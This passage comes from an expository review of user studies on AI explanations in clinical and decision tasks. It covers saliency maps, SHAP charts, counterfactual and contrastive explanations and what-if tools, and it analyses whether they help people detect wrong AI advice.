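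Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. A colored patch over the ribs is a warning only to someone who knows that the color marks the basis of the diagnosis. A clinician might also attribute the patch to an imprecise map.

### When the reasons look right

A display that highlights features a competent assessor would also consider tends to confirm the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* treats a heat map centred on the jaw and neck as "construct validation", meaning evidence that the model measures what it should. *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (2026) is more cautious, noting that a match between a heat map and the regions experts consider important does not show how the network reached its answer. Even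 so, experts reported more trust after seeing the maps in 86.7% of the study's evaluations. The maps worked less well on staining artefacts and overlapping cells, where human checks matter most.

Kayser and colleagues separated the quality of the explanation from the correctness of the advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 images in four sets of 20: one with the AI's advice alone, one with a saliency map, one with a written explanation and one with both. The AI suggested one finding per image and was right 70% of the time. Three expert radiologists rated how much of each explanation was clinically correct, so an explanation could get a high rating even when the advice was wrong.

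Saliency maps helped when their quality matched the correctness of the advice. A poor map gave people a reason to doubt wrong advice, and a good map alongside right advice supported a correct answer. Accuracy with the maps fell by 4.9 points when the two did not match, as when a good map made wrong advice more convincing or a poor map cast doubt on right advice.

Participants responded less to the quality of written explanations than to that of saliency maps, and they accepted the advice more often overall when it came with text. They were 6.2 points less accurate with text than with saliency maps when the advice was wrong, but 6.6 points more accurate when the advice was right and the explanation was poor. Across all images, accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions.

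The combination of map and text did best when the quality of the explanation matched that of the advice, at 6.3 points above advice alone. This advantage remained significant after correction for multiple tests, although some of the study's other effects did not. But in practice, assessors do not know in advance whether the two match.

The participants' preferences were a poor guide to how well the displays worked. On average, they ranked written explanations first and saliency maps last, below even advice without an explanation. They also thought the AI with saliency maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although both used the same classifier.

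### Highlighted words and bar charts

Before 2020, many experiments found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed several of these experiments and found that the AI had been more accurate than the people it advised. When the AI is more accurate, an explanation can improve people's decisions just by making them accept more advice. Their own experiments, with 1,626 crowd workers, used cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

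In two of the tasks, participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each task. One group saw the AI's answer with a confidence figure, and another also saw highlights on the words that LIME identified as most influential. Participants saw the advice from the start and learned after each review whether they were correct.

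On the beer reviews, participants were right 82% of the time unaided, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence figure, and 88% with highlights. The one-point difference between the last two groups could be chance, but highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

On the book reviews, highlights instead improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes were obvious, since most unaided participants got those reviews right, and that participants learned to rely on it less. A third task, with logic questions from the American law school admission test, also showed a loss of accuracy on wrong advice, but its explanations were written arguments. The evidence on highlighted words therefore comes from two tasks with opposite results, each with only eight wrong AI answers. This is weak support for the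 paper's general conclusion that explanations increase acceptance of the AI's advice whether or not it is correct.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence against the AI's answer whenever its confidence was below a threshold, as it was for seven of the eight wrong answers in each review task. People agreed with the AI less often on low-confidence reviews when they saw this evidence, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Replacing LIME's highlights with phrases a researcher chose by hand made no significant difference either.

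Chen and colleagues' study was much smaller, with 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning. Half did the income task and half the biography task. Each person first judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with AI advice while thinking aloud. They saw a salient-feature explanation for eight cases and, for the other eight, two similar past cases with the AI's answers and the true outcomes. The AI was right on five of the eight cases in each set.

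The counts that Chen and colleagues report give the following accuracy for the salient-feature cases:

| Task and advice | Judgements | Correct alone | Correct with advice and salient features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, AI right | 65 | 74% | 86% |
| Income, AI wrong | 39 | 36% | 18% |
| Biography, AI right | 65 | 72% | 89% |
| Biography, AI wrong | 39 | 44% | 23% |

Across both tasks, participants switched from a correct first answer to wrong AI advice in 18 of 31 cases (58%), which is overreliance in the strict sense. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 25 of 35 cases.

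The income task has only two possible answers, so counting any answer that differs from the advice as a rejection also gives a rough estimate of discrimination (d′). For the salient-feature cases, d′ fell from about 0.28 when people answered alone to 0.17 when they answered with the display. For the cases with similar examples, it rose from about 0.50 to 1.03. These figures pool 13 people's answers and are imprecise. The study also had no advice-only condition, so the advice itself may have caused much of the lost accuracy in the salient-feature cases.

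The recordings show that people may accept the AI's advice even when its explanation looks wrong to them. In 4 of the 10 biography cases where participants gave up a correct answer, they disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted words seemed meaningless, but still followed the AI. In a few other cases, participants rejected correct advice, mainly because they disagreed with a detail of the explanation, such as the exact weight of a feature. Highlights can also change how people read a case. One participant in Chen and colleagues' study described scanning the coloured words instead of reading more, and some participants in Bansal and colleagues' study used the highlights to get through the reviews faster.

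### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent publications have not overturned these findings, but few test highlighted features separately on right and wrong advice. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy could also combine a gain on right advice with a loss on wrong advice, as it did for the beer reviews.

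*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists reviewed 912 images, and when they saw Grad-CAM heat maps, their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by 25%. But they always read the images without the maps first, so some of both improvements may have come from looking a second time.

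*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites an earlier experiment in which showing people salient features led them to accept correct advice more often without making them worse at overriding wrong advice. In the paper's own experiment, participants judged used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some also saw what each source indicated separately. When the sources agreed, this display made people follow the AI more, although the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed. When they disagreed, the display did not change people's decisions. Like a salient-feature explanation, though not one in the usual sense, the display shows people which evidence supports the advice, and they treated consistent evidence as a sign that the answer was correct.

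An explanation can expose an error only if people read it. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked online participants to predict whether university students would drop out. The 283 people in the analysis gave their own answer before seeing the AI's answer, which in most cases came with the most important features shown as highlights, a bar chart or text. In part of the study, the researchers hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the incorrect option, and 87% of those shown it did not follow it.

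That test was hard to pass because it came with the easiest case, and everyone had already given the same correct answer as the AI. Participants also moved on from other cases within five seconds 44.8% of the time. They spent about 46% less time on the final decision when the AI agreed with their first answer, so they would probably scrutinize a mistake less if the AI had made it too.

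## Explanations that say what would change the AI's answer

A counterfactual explanation for a refused loan might be that the bank's model would have approved a loan $10,000 smaller. Applicants can use this to get a different result next time. An assessor can use it to check the AI because, unlike a bar chart of salient features, it gives a cut-off to compare with the case.

### Where the answer flips

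In the invented movement example, the camera's readings gave a score of 0.66, which is 0.06 above the threshold for "full range". Dividing 0.06 by a reading's weight shows how far that reading would have to fall, with the others unchanged, for the score to reach the threshold. For the elbow, 0.06 ÷ 0.5 = 0.12, so the answer changes to "limited range" if the reading drops below 0.78.

| | Camera reading | Answer flips below | Change needed | True value |
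|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow bend | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.7 |
| Shoulder lift | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Trunk steadiness | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.3 |

Suppose the therapist reads that the answer would be "limited range" if elbow bend were below 0.78. She only has to judge from the video whether the elbow bent more or less than that, not estimate the exact value. The true value of 0.7 is below the cut-off, so a careful look could reveal the error. Whenever a single misread input causes a wrong answer in a model of this kind, the true value must lie beyond that input's cut-off, because correcting the reading would flip the answer. The difference can still be too small to see, and a therapist would probably need the cut-off in degrees or as a picture.

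The statements about the shoulder and the trunk are equally true, but they would not help her find this error. If the display mentioned only the shoulder, she would see that it was well above 0.30 and perhaps become more confident in the wrong answer. Combinations of smaller changes can also change the answer. With elbow bend at 0.82, shoulder lift at 0.57 and trunk steadiness at 0.25, the score is 0.599 and the answer is "limited range". There are infinitely many such combinations, and the one the system displays influences where the assessor looks.

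A counterfactual can also show that the model uses a bad rule. The shoulder statement implies that the patient would have got a worse result by lifting the shoulder less. But a raised shoulder can be a sign of compensation, so a therapist might object that it should not improve the result. She could then doubt the AI's answer even though the shoulder reading is correct.

### How software finds a counterfactual

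Software usually treats the choice as an optimisation problem. In a widely used formulation from 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell look for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, x′ is the altered case, f is the model and y′ is the output that x′ should produce. The first term is large when the model's output for x′ is far from y′, and the second is large when x′ is far from x. λ sets the balance between them. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

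Distance is the sum of the changes to each input, with each change divided by how much that input typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ÷ MADᵢ

MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance of an input's values from their own median. Dividing by it makes a change in an input that varies widely count for less. This can determine which explanation the assessor sees. In the movement example, the elbow needs the smallest change if the software just adds up the changes. But suppose the median absolute deviations are 0.05 for the elbow, 0.15 for the shoulder and 0.20 for the trunk. The distances are then 2.4, 2.0 and 1.0, so the software would display the trunk change and the therapist would check a reading that the camera got right.

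Showing several counterfactuals reduces this risk, provided that they are not near copies of each other. A method called DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), which Ramaravind Mothilal, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan published in 2020, searches for a set of k altered cases c₁ to cₖ that minimises

(1/k) Σ loss(f(cᵢ), y′) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ × diversity(c₁, …, cₖ)

The loss penalizes cases that do not produce the desired answer, the middle term keeps the cases close to the original, and the last term rewards diversity. DiCE measures diversity by giving each pair of cases a similarity of 1 ÷ (1 + the distance between them), arranging the similarities in a matrix and taking its determinant. For two cases with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². If distance is the plain sum of changes, an elbow counterfactual at 0.78 and another at 0.77 have a diversity of about 0.02. Pairing the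 elbow counterfactual with the one for the trunk gives 0.43.

Neither formula stops the software from proposing a case that could not exist. For instance, a trunk steadiness below 0.10 might be impossible for someone who can lift a cup. Designers can add a penalty for cases unlike any in the data, or set limits on the search. For the house-price study in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, described below, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) did not let the software change the postcode, shrink the living area below 30 square metres or propose a construction year after 2024.

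*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) found that developers claim their counterfactual explanations are good for users because they are close to the original case, plausible, possible to act on, varied, or limited to a few changes. Most of these claims rest on intuition. A review the paper cites found that only 21% of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations included any test with users, and about 7% tested the specific properties of the proposed method.

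Some of these aims also suit a loan applicant better than an assessor. Applicants need changes they can make, while assessors who want to catch errors need to know about the inputs most likely to be wrong, whether or not anyone could change them.

### Important inputs that do not affect the decision

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) argues that highlighting salient features is a poor way to explain decisions. Methods such as SHAP divide the model's score among its inputs, but a system usually makes a decision by comparing that score with a threshold. So an input can have a large effect on the score without changing the decision.

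Their example has three inputs, A, B and C, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent. The score is

A + B + 10 × A × C + 10 × B × C

and the system makes a positive decision if the score is at least 1. When all three inputs are present, the score is 22. SHAP gives A and B a contribution of 6 each and C a contribution of 10, so a salient-feature display would put C first. But C adds to the score only when A or B is present, and in that case the score is already high enough. Removing C never changes the decision.

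SHAP can also divide up the decision itself, treating a positive decision as 1 and a negative one as 0. This solves the problem with C, whose contribution becomes zero, while A and B get 0.5 each. However, Fernández-Loría and colleagues show that these weights still do not reveal the rule, because two different rules can produce the same weights:

| Rule for a positive decision | Contributions of A, B and C | What would reverse the decision |
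|---|---|---|
| A or B is present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing both A and B |
| A and B are both present | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | removing A, or removing B |

The difference matters to someone checking the inputs, because an error in A alone would make the decision wrong under the second rule but not under the first.

Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that meets two conditions. Replacing all the inputs in the set with preset values, such as the averages, must change the decision, and replacing only some of them must not change it. The second condition excludes irrelevant inputs. A decision can have several such explanations. For one refused credit application, they list three: an above-average loan amount, a below-average income, and a pair of below-average credit scores.

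Preset values give a different result from a free search. In the movement example, replacing the elbow reading with its average of 0.5 lowers the score to 0.46 and flips the answer. Replacing the shoulder reading gives 0.64 and replacing the trunk reading raises the score to 0.72, so neither flips the answer. Elbow bend is therefore the only explanation under this definition, although a free search could also have returned the shoulder or the trunk.

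When several explanations exist, a cost function can rank them. Fernández-Loría and colleagues use the example of a system that warns a man about a high risk of heart attack. Telling him that the system would not have warned a woman may be accurate, but he cannot act on it. Giving the change of sex an infinite cost keeps it out of the explanation. In assessment, a designer could set the costs to favour inputs that the sensor often misreads.

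The argument is convincing for answers that depend on a threshold. It is weaker when assessors use the score itself, such as an essay mark or an estimated risk, because every contribution to the score then matters. Fernández-Loría and colleagues also do not fault SHAP for performing poorly at a task it was not designed for. Their examples show what each type of explanation reveals about a model, but experiments are needed to determine whether people catch more errors as a result.

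### Why one answer and not another

A contrastive explanation explains why the AI gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. Researchers often confuse it with a counterfactual, which describes how the inputs would have to change to get a different answer. If a movement can score 0, 1 or 2, a contrastive explanation might explain why it scored a 1 rather than a 2, while a counterfactual might describe how much further the arm would have to move to score a 2. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distinction is less clear when there are only two possible answers.

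The experiment tested whether people learn more when an explanation addresses the answer they were likely to give. The 628 participants chose the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people with different goals, fitness levels and preferences. This task is closer to recommending a treatment than to grading, but each case had a reference answer from a model that the researchers had trained on an exercise scientist's choices. Participants did five cases alone, then 14 under one of five conditions, then another five alone. The simulated AI was right 71.4% of the time.

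One group had no AI. Another saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation of that suggestion alone. Two groups saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's suggestion with an alternative. The alternative was a choice predicted to be popular for one group and a random choice for the other. The last group answered first, then saw an explanation comparing the AI's suggestion with their own answer.

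| Condition | Correct afterwards, without AI | Correct with AI | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted foil | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrastive, after own answer | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People who saw contrastive explanations with a predicted foil did better on the final cases than those who saw ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The group without AI got only 32% of these cases right. But contrastive explanations did not significantly change accuracy while the AI was present, or how often people accepted wrong advice. People accepted 54% of wrong advice with a random foil and 58% with ordinary explanations, which was not a significant difference. When the AI was wrong, participants across the groups with AI were right in only 14% of cases, compared with 29% of the same cases for people without AI.

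The experiment was a hard test for contrastive explanations because the foil was never the correct answer when the AI was wrong. The simulated AI suggested the most popular wrong choice, and the predicted foil was the next most popular wrong choice, so the explanation gave reasons to prefer the AI's wrong answer to an even worse one. The 58% also includes wrong answers that people would have chosen without help.

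Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not reduce overreliance either, although earlier research had found that it does. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that an explanation aimed at a person's own choice is more persuasive. They also cite a fact-checking study in which showing people a language model's evidence both for and against a claim reduced overreliance on its wrong verdicts. Their own contrastive explanations could mention an advantage of the alternative but always concluded that the AI's suggestion was better.

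### An experiment with loan applications

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) compared counterfactuals with other explanations in an experiment with 288 online participants, most of whom had little experience with loans. Participants accepted or rejected loan applications described by eleven attributes. They practised on eight applications with feedback, then decided eight more without it and earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

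The researchers divided participants among six conditions. One group worked without AI, and another saw the AI's answer, its confidence in that answer and its general accuracy. The other four groups saw the same information plus one type of explanation:

- three similar past applications with the AI's answers
- a SHAP bar chart
- an if-then rule
- three counterfactuals from DiCE, with the changed values highlighted.

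Participants who got advice saw it from the start.

Participants saw that the AI had been right on about 83% of test cases, but the researchers chose eight applications on which it was right only five times (62.5%). Its confidence was also misleading, since it was right on two of the four high-confidence applications and three of the four low-confidence ones.

| Advice | AI's confidence | Participants who accepted it, by application |
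|---|---|---|
| Right | high | 90%, 85% |
| Right | low | 71%, 56%, 44% |
| Wrong | high | 85%, 73% |
| Wrong | low | 72% |

On average, people accepted 77% of wrong advice but only 69% of right advice. Their d′ was about −0.2, which means they distinguished wrong advice from right slightly worse than chance. They made the correct decision 52% of the time and would have reached 62.5% by accepting all the advice. High confidence multiplied the odds of agreeing with the AI by about 3.4.

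Before collecting data, Cau and Spano predicted that feature-based explanations (the SHAP charts) would produce the highest accuracy. The data did not support this. The estimated gain in log-odds was 0.34 for feature-based explanations (p = 0.035) and 0.39 for counterfactuals (p = 0.015). Neither met the threshold of p < 0.01, which the researchers used because they tested several hypotheses.

Cau and Spano then ran exploratory analyses that took into account whether the advice was right. Counterfactuals were associated with a gain in accuracy of 0.87 log-odds (p = 0.0015) and an interaction of −0.84 with right advice (p = 0.013), meaning that the gain was smaller when the advice was right. Cau and Spano interpret these results as an overall gain in accuracy, with a possible loss when the advice is right. That possible loss conflicts with their other conclusion, that counterfactuals made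 people follow right advice more often, because anyone who follows right advice in a two-way decision is correct.

The figures make more sense if the 0.87 applies only to wrong advice. In such a regression, the main figure is the effect in a reference category, and the interaction is the adjustment for the other category. If wrong advice was the reference category, the effect on right advice was 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03. The overall gain of 0.39 supports this reading, since averaging 0.87 for three applications and 0.03 for five gives about 0.35, while reversing the two effects gives about 0.55. A separate interaction of +0.98 for agreement with the AI also fits, because people who reject more wrong advice become relatively more likely to agree when the advice is right. But the paper doesn't state its reference category, so this is an inference.

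It is also unclear which group the counterfactual group was compared with. The paper calls the condition without AI its baseline, but the percentages in its appendix correspond to 240 people, the number who saw advice. If the baseline was the group without AI, correct advice with counterfactuals would have barely improved accuracy over no advice. That seems unlikely, so the baseline was more likely the group that saw advice without an explanation.

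On this reading, counterfactuals helped people tell right advice from wrong. An increase of 0.87 in log-odds multiplies the odds of a correct decision by about 2.4, which would raise accuracy on wrong advice from, say, 20% to 37%. With no change in accuracy on right advice, overall accuracy would rise by 6.4 points in the experiment, where 37.5% of the advice was wrong (0.375 × 17). If the AI were wrong only 17% of the time, as in its original tests, the gain would be about 3 points.

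This is one of the more encouraging results for counterfactuals, but it comes from an unplanned analysis of three wrong AI answers that about 48 people saw with counterfactuals. One application with an especially revealing set of counterfactuals could have produced much of the effect. The analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between applications, so it gives little reason to expect the same result with other loans. Similar past applications, shown in almost the same layout, had no measurable effect, which at least suggests that the layout was not responsible.

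Participants found the counterfactual explanations harder to understand than the SHAP charts. Cau and Spano expected people who enjoy demanding thinking to benefit more from explanations, but found no difference in accuracy between high and low scorers on this trait. Participants' ratings of each decision's difficulty showed another interaction between counterfactuals and right advice, of −0.48 on a seven-point scale. Right advice was easier to deal with relative to wrong advice when counterfactuals were present, but this does not establish that counterfactuals made the task easier overall.

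### Ranges instead of single values

An ordinary counterfactual gives one alternative value for each input it changes, while an interval counterfactual gives a range for every input. In the movement example, an interval counterfactual might be that the answer is "limited range" whenever elbow bend is between 0.62 and 0.72, shoulder lift between 0.55 and 0.65, and trunk steadiness between 0.25 and 0.35. Even with all three at the top of their ranges, the score is only 0.595. The patient's true values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 fall inside these ranges, so a therapist could recognise the patient in the description without judging an exact cut-off.

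Röber and colleagues tested this type of explanation with 236 online participants who estimated the prices of Dutch houses. Participants saw the AI's estimate either alone or with a SHAP explanation, a single-value counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The counterfactuals described how the house would have to differ for the AI's estimate to be €50,000 lower. They judged 20 houses this way and learned the true price after each one.

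People who saw intervals came significantly closer to the true prices than those who saw no explanation. The improvements with SHAP (p = 0.16) and single-value counterfactuals (p = 0.08) were not significant. The differences between the three types of explanation were not significant either, although the abstract calls intervals clearly superior to the other two.

In the next part, participants saw only the descriptions of 20 more houses and estimated both each one's price and what the AI would predict. None of the explanations significantly changed either estimate. Finally, for each of 30 houses, participants chose between giving their own estimate and using the AI's without seeing it first. People who had seen intervals chose the AI more often than the group without explanations, except when the researchers hid three of the ten features.

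Röber and colleagues treat this choice as a sign of trust. It may have been sensible, since participants tended to make larger errors on their own. But the study did not vary the AI's accuracy or report results separately for its good and bad estimates, so it is unclear whether the intervals helped people recognise bad estimates or only made them more willing to use all the estimates.

### Learning from counterfactuals and liking them

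Warren and colleagues tested whether counterfactuals teach people how a system behaves. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that predicted whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on the amount drunk, drinking time, body weight, gender and whether the stomach was full. In 40 practice cases, participants guessed the app's answer and then saw it with an explanation. A counterfactual explanation might be that John would have been under the limit with three units instead of five, while a causal explanation would be that he was over the limit because he drank five. A control group saw only a description of the result. Participants then predicted the app's answers in 40 new cases without feedback.

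| Explanation | Correct predictions, both parts | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Description only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals led to more correct predictions than plain descriptions did, though guessing would get 50% right. People rated counterfactuals much higher than causal explanations for satisfaction and trust, but the difference in accuracy was not significant. They therefore preferred counterfactuals to causal explanations by more than the gain in accuracy justified. They did not rate counterfactuals significantly higher than plain descriptions, so part of this preference could come from a dislike of causal explanations.

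Participants also made better predictions when the researchers asked them to focus on gender or stomach fullness, which have two possible values, than on weight or duration, which are continuous. In the second part, accuracy improved for the two-valued features but not for the continuous ones, regardless of the type of explanation. The number of values may matter more than the type of feature, since the cases included 60 different durations and 36 different weights. Counterfactual methods generally ignore the difference between two-valued and continuous features. For the therapist in the invented example, a statement about whether the shoulder rose could be easier to use than one about elbow bend falling below 0.78.

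Someone can learn to predict an app's answers without learning to tell when they are wrong. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that did look at wrong advice, using an app that helped people with diabetes choose insulin doses. Participants who saw contrastive rules reported understanding the system better than those without explanations, but they were no better at predicting its advice and tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

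## What-if explanations that let assessors change the inputs

A "what-if" explanation can be a counterfactual written by the system, as in Lee and Chew's study, or a tool that lets the assessor change the case. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) built both into a loan-approval system for *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. When a user asks for the smallest change that would reverse the AI's answer, the system finds it without the user entering any values. In the what-if function, the user enters new values and gets the model's answer for the altered applicant.

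With a counterfactual, the software decides which inputs the assessor thinks about. With a what-if tool, that depends on the assessor's own doubts.

### Testing a doubt about one reading

In the invented movement example, a therapist could watch the video, think the elbow bent less than the camera's reading of 0.9, and enter 0.7 instead. The score falls to 0.56, below the threshold of 0.6, and the answer changes from "full range" to "limited range". She now knows the AI's answer depends on a reading she doubts.

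The tool shows how much her doubt about a reading affects the answer, not whether the camera was wrong. If the elbow had been at 0.9 and she had misjudged the video, entering 0.7 would have changed the answer in the same way, and she might have rejected correct advice. If she had doubted the shoulder reading instead and entered 0.4 rather than 0.6, the score would have been 0.62 and the answer would have stayed the same, so that doubt alone would have given her no reason to reject the advice.

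A therapist who trusts the camera has no reason to enter 0.7. A counterfactual showing that the answer changes at an elbow value of 0.78 might prompt her to look at the arm again. She could also find that cut-off by moving a slider until the answer changed, but only if she thought to try the elbow.

The therapist's doubt also has to concern something she can edit. The three readings in the example have familiar names and simple scales. A network that reads X-rays takes pixels as inputs, so there is no obvious slider for making a shadow on the lung slightly smaller. She also cannot enter an objection about something the model does not measure, such as the patient steadying the arm on a table.

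Finally, the model has to give sensible answers for the edited case. A weighted sum does, but a more complex model may give arbitrary answers for combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data. *Interactive Example-based Explanations to Improve Health Professionals’ Onboarding with AI* (Lee, Ng and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network for stroke assessment whose inputs include the angle of the elbow and the distance from the wrist to the head. These usually change together when a patient lifts a cup, so a therapist who edited only the angle might describe a position that no patient could reach. The problem does not arise in this system because therapists browse similar past patients rather than editing inputs.

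Edits that leave the answer unchanged can be falsely reassuring:

| Edit | New score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Elbow from 0.9 to 0.8 | 0.61 | full range |
| Shoulder from 0.6 to 0.4 | 0.62 | full range |
| Trunk from 0.3 to 0.2 | 0.63 | full range |
| All three together | 0.54 | limited range |

A therapist who made the three single edits might conclude that the wrong answer, "full range", was safe. Her change to the elbow was in the right direction but too small, and she did not try the changes together. Someone who already agrees with the AI may also stop after one or two edits that support its answer.

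### Guessing the model's response from salient features

An assessor with a chart of salient features may still need to edit the inputs to see how they affect the score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that for many models, inferring this from such a chart can be no better than guessing. For example, even if the elbow's bar points towards "full range", a lower elbow reading might not lower the score.

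Their main theorem applies to explanation methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its average output for a comparison group.
- Linearity means that if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, an input's contribution is the same as if its function were the whole model.

SHAP has both properties, and so does another common method called integrated gradients.

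The theorem also assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, and that the comparison group includes values outside the range of changes that interests the assessor. The model must come from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but weighted sums do not.

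Suppose an assessor uses some rule to decide, from the contributions alone, whether raising an input would raise or lower the model's output. The rule's specificity is its lowest chance of being correct across all the models whose output would rise. Its sensitivity is its lowest chance of being correct across all those whose output would fall. Bilodeau and colleagues show that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

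so the two can never add up to more than 100%. Tossing a coin already achieves that, with 50% for each.

Three invented models show why. Their only input is the elbow reading, which is 0.9 for the patient and below 0.5 for everyone in the comparison group.

| Model | Score at 0.8 | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1.0 | Average score of comparison group | Elbow's contribution at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
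| A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |

When a model has one input, completeness means that the input's contribution must equal the score at 0.9 minus the comparison group's average score. The elbow therefore contributes +0.2 in both A and B, but lowering its reading to 0.8 would lower A's score and raise B's. Models A and C respond identically to small changes in the reading, yet the elbow contributes nothing in C because C gives the comparison group higher scores. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs, since a flexible family of models includes some that ignore all inputs but one.

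The theorem concerns what a method can guarantee across a family of models, so a particular chart may still be informative. The theorem does not apply to an assessor who knows that the model is simple. A therapist who knew that the movement score was a weighted sum could divide the elbow's contribution, 0.20, by its distance from the average, 0.4, to get its weight, 0.5.

The problem also occurs outside contrived models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained neural networks on five data tables and three image collections, then checked whether the contributions showed how the output responded to small changes in an input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost all of these tests. Methods that examine the model only near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tables but not on the images.

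They propose instead changing the inputs and querying the model repeatedly, as a what-if tool does. Suppose that a model's output never changes faster than its input, and that the output moves by at least 1% somewhere within a 5% change to one input. By their formula, trying five random values in that range would reveal the effect at least 92% of the time. For ten inputs that can change together, they estimate that a test with over 90% sensitivity needs roughly 20,000 queries. That is too many for an assessor to run with sliders, although software can do it.

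### Editable profiles and biographies

*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tested whether online workers make better decisions when they can edit the inputs, using three tasks. In two of them, participants read seven details about a defendant. They predicted whether the defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release in one task, and whether the defendant would reoffend within two years in the other. Participants could use sliders and menus to change the details in a "what-if scenario profile" beside the real one and see how each change affected the AI's prediction. In the third task, they read a short biography and chose the person's profession, and they could delete words to see whether the AI's answer changed.

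Each task had six groups of 216 people. Some groups had the editing tools during training, some also had them while making decisions, and others saw only the AI's answer with fixed highlights or worked without AI. Everyone judged 20 cases. Ten resembled the AI's training data, and the other ten involved younger defendants or shorter biographies than any in that data. The AI was right on about 55 to 68% of the defendants and 77 to 84% of the biographies, depending on the task and type of case.

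People who could edit the cases did not accept significantly less wrong advice than people who saw fixed highlights, in any of the three tasks or for either type of case. They were not significantly more accurate either.

Liu and colleagues chart how often people agreed with right and wrong advice. On biographies, people agreed with the AI close to 20 percentage points more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and with some displays the difference reached 30 to 40 points on the short biographies. The results were much worse in the pretrial task, where people who had the editing tool throughout agreed with the AI significantly more often when it was wrong than when it was right (p < 0.05), at least for defendants who resembled those in the training data.

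Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 15 students use the system. Some ignored the editing tool until prompted, while others played with it at length. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do". Another used it on the first few examples to learn where the AI's answer changed, then stopped. In response, the researchers added a video demonstration and a counter that reminded people to use the tool. They also suggest that software could propose counterfactuals as a starting point, because people may struggle to think of useful changes themselves.

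In the main experiment, participants with editing tools took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others. In both defendant tasks, people with the tools were more likely to call the AI's help useful, although their decisions were no better. When giving reasons for their decisions, they named age and type of offence more often and prior convictions less often in the pretrial task, and race and sex more often in the reoffending task. Liu and colleagues worry that interactive explanations may reinforce people's biases. That is plausible when users choose what to change, but the survey did not record which edits led people to these reasons.

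The study was not a strong test of what-if tools. The groups that could edit cases also got a table of the model's weights, and in the biography task they could adjust the number of highlighted words. All the models were linear, so the weights already showed which way each change would move the score, and editing cases could reveal little more. Unlike the therapist, who could watch the video, participants also had nothing to check a profile against. They could see what the AI would predict for an older defendant, but they could not find out whether the recorded age was wrong.

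### A dashboard and a chat assistant

He and colleagues had 306 online participants judge whether ten loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and decided again. The AI was right on seven applicants and wrong on three. One group saw only the AI's answer, and the other four could also consult five types of explanation:

- a plot of how a feature generally affects the model's predictions
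- a SHAP chart
- the smallest change that would reverse the answer
- the what-if function
- the path through a decision tree.

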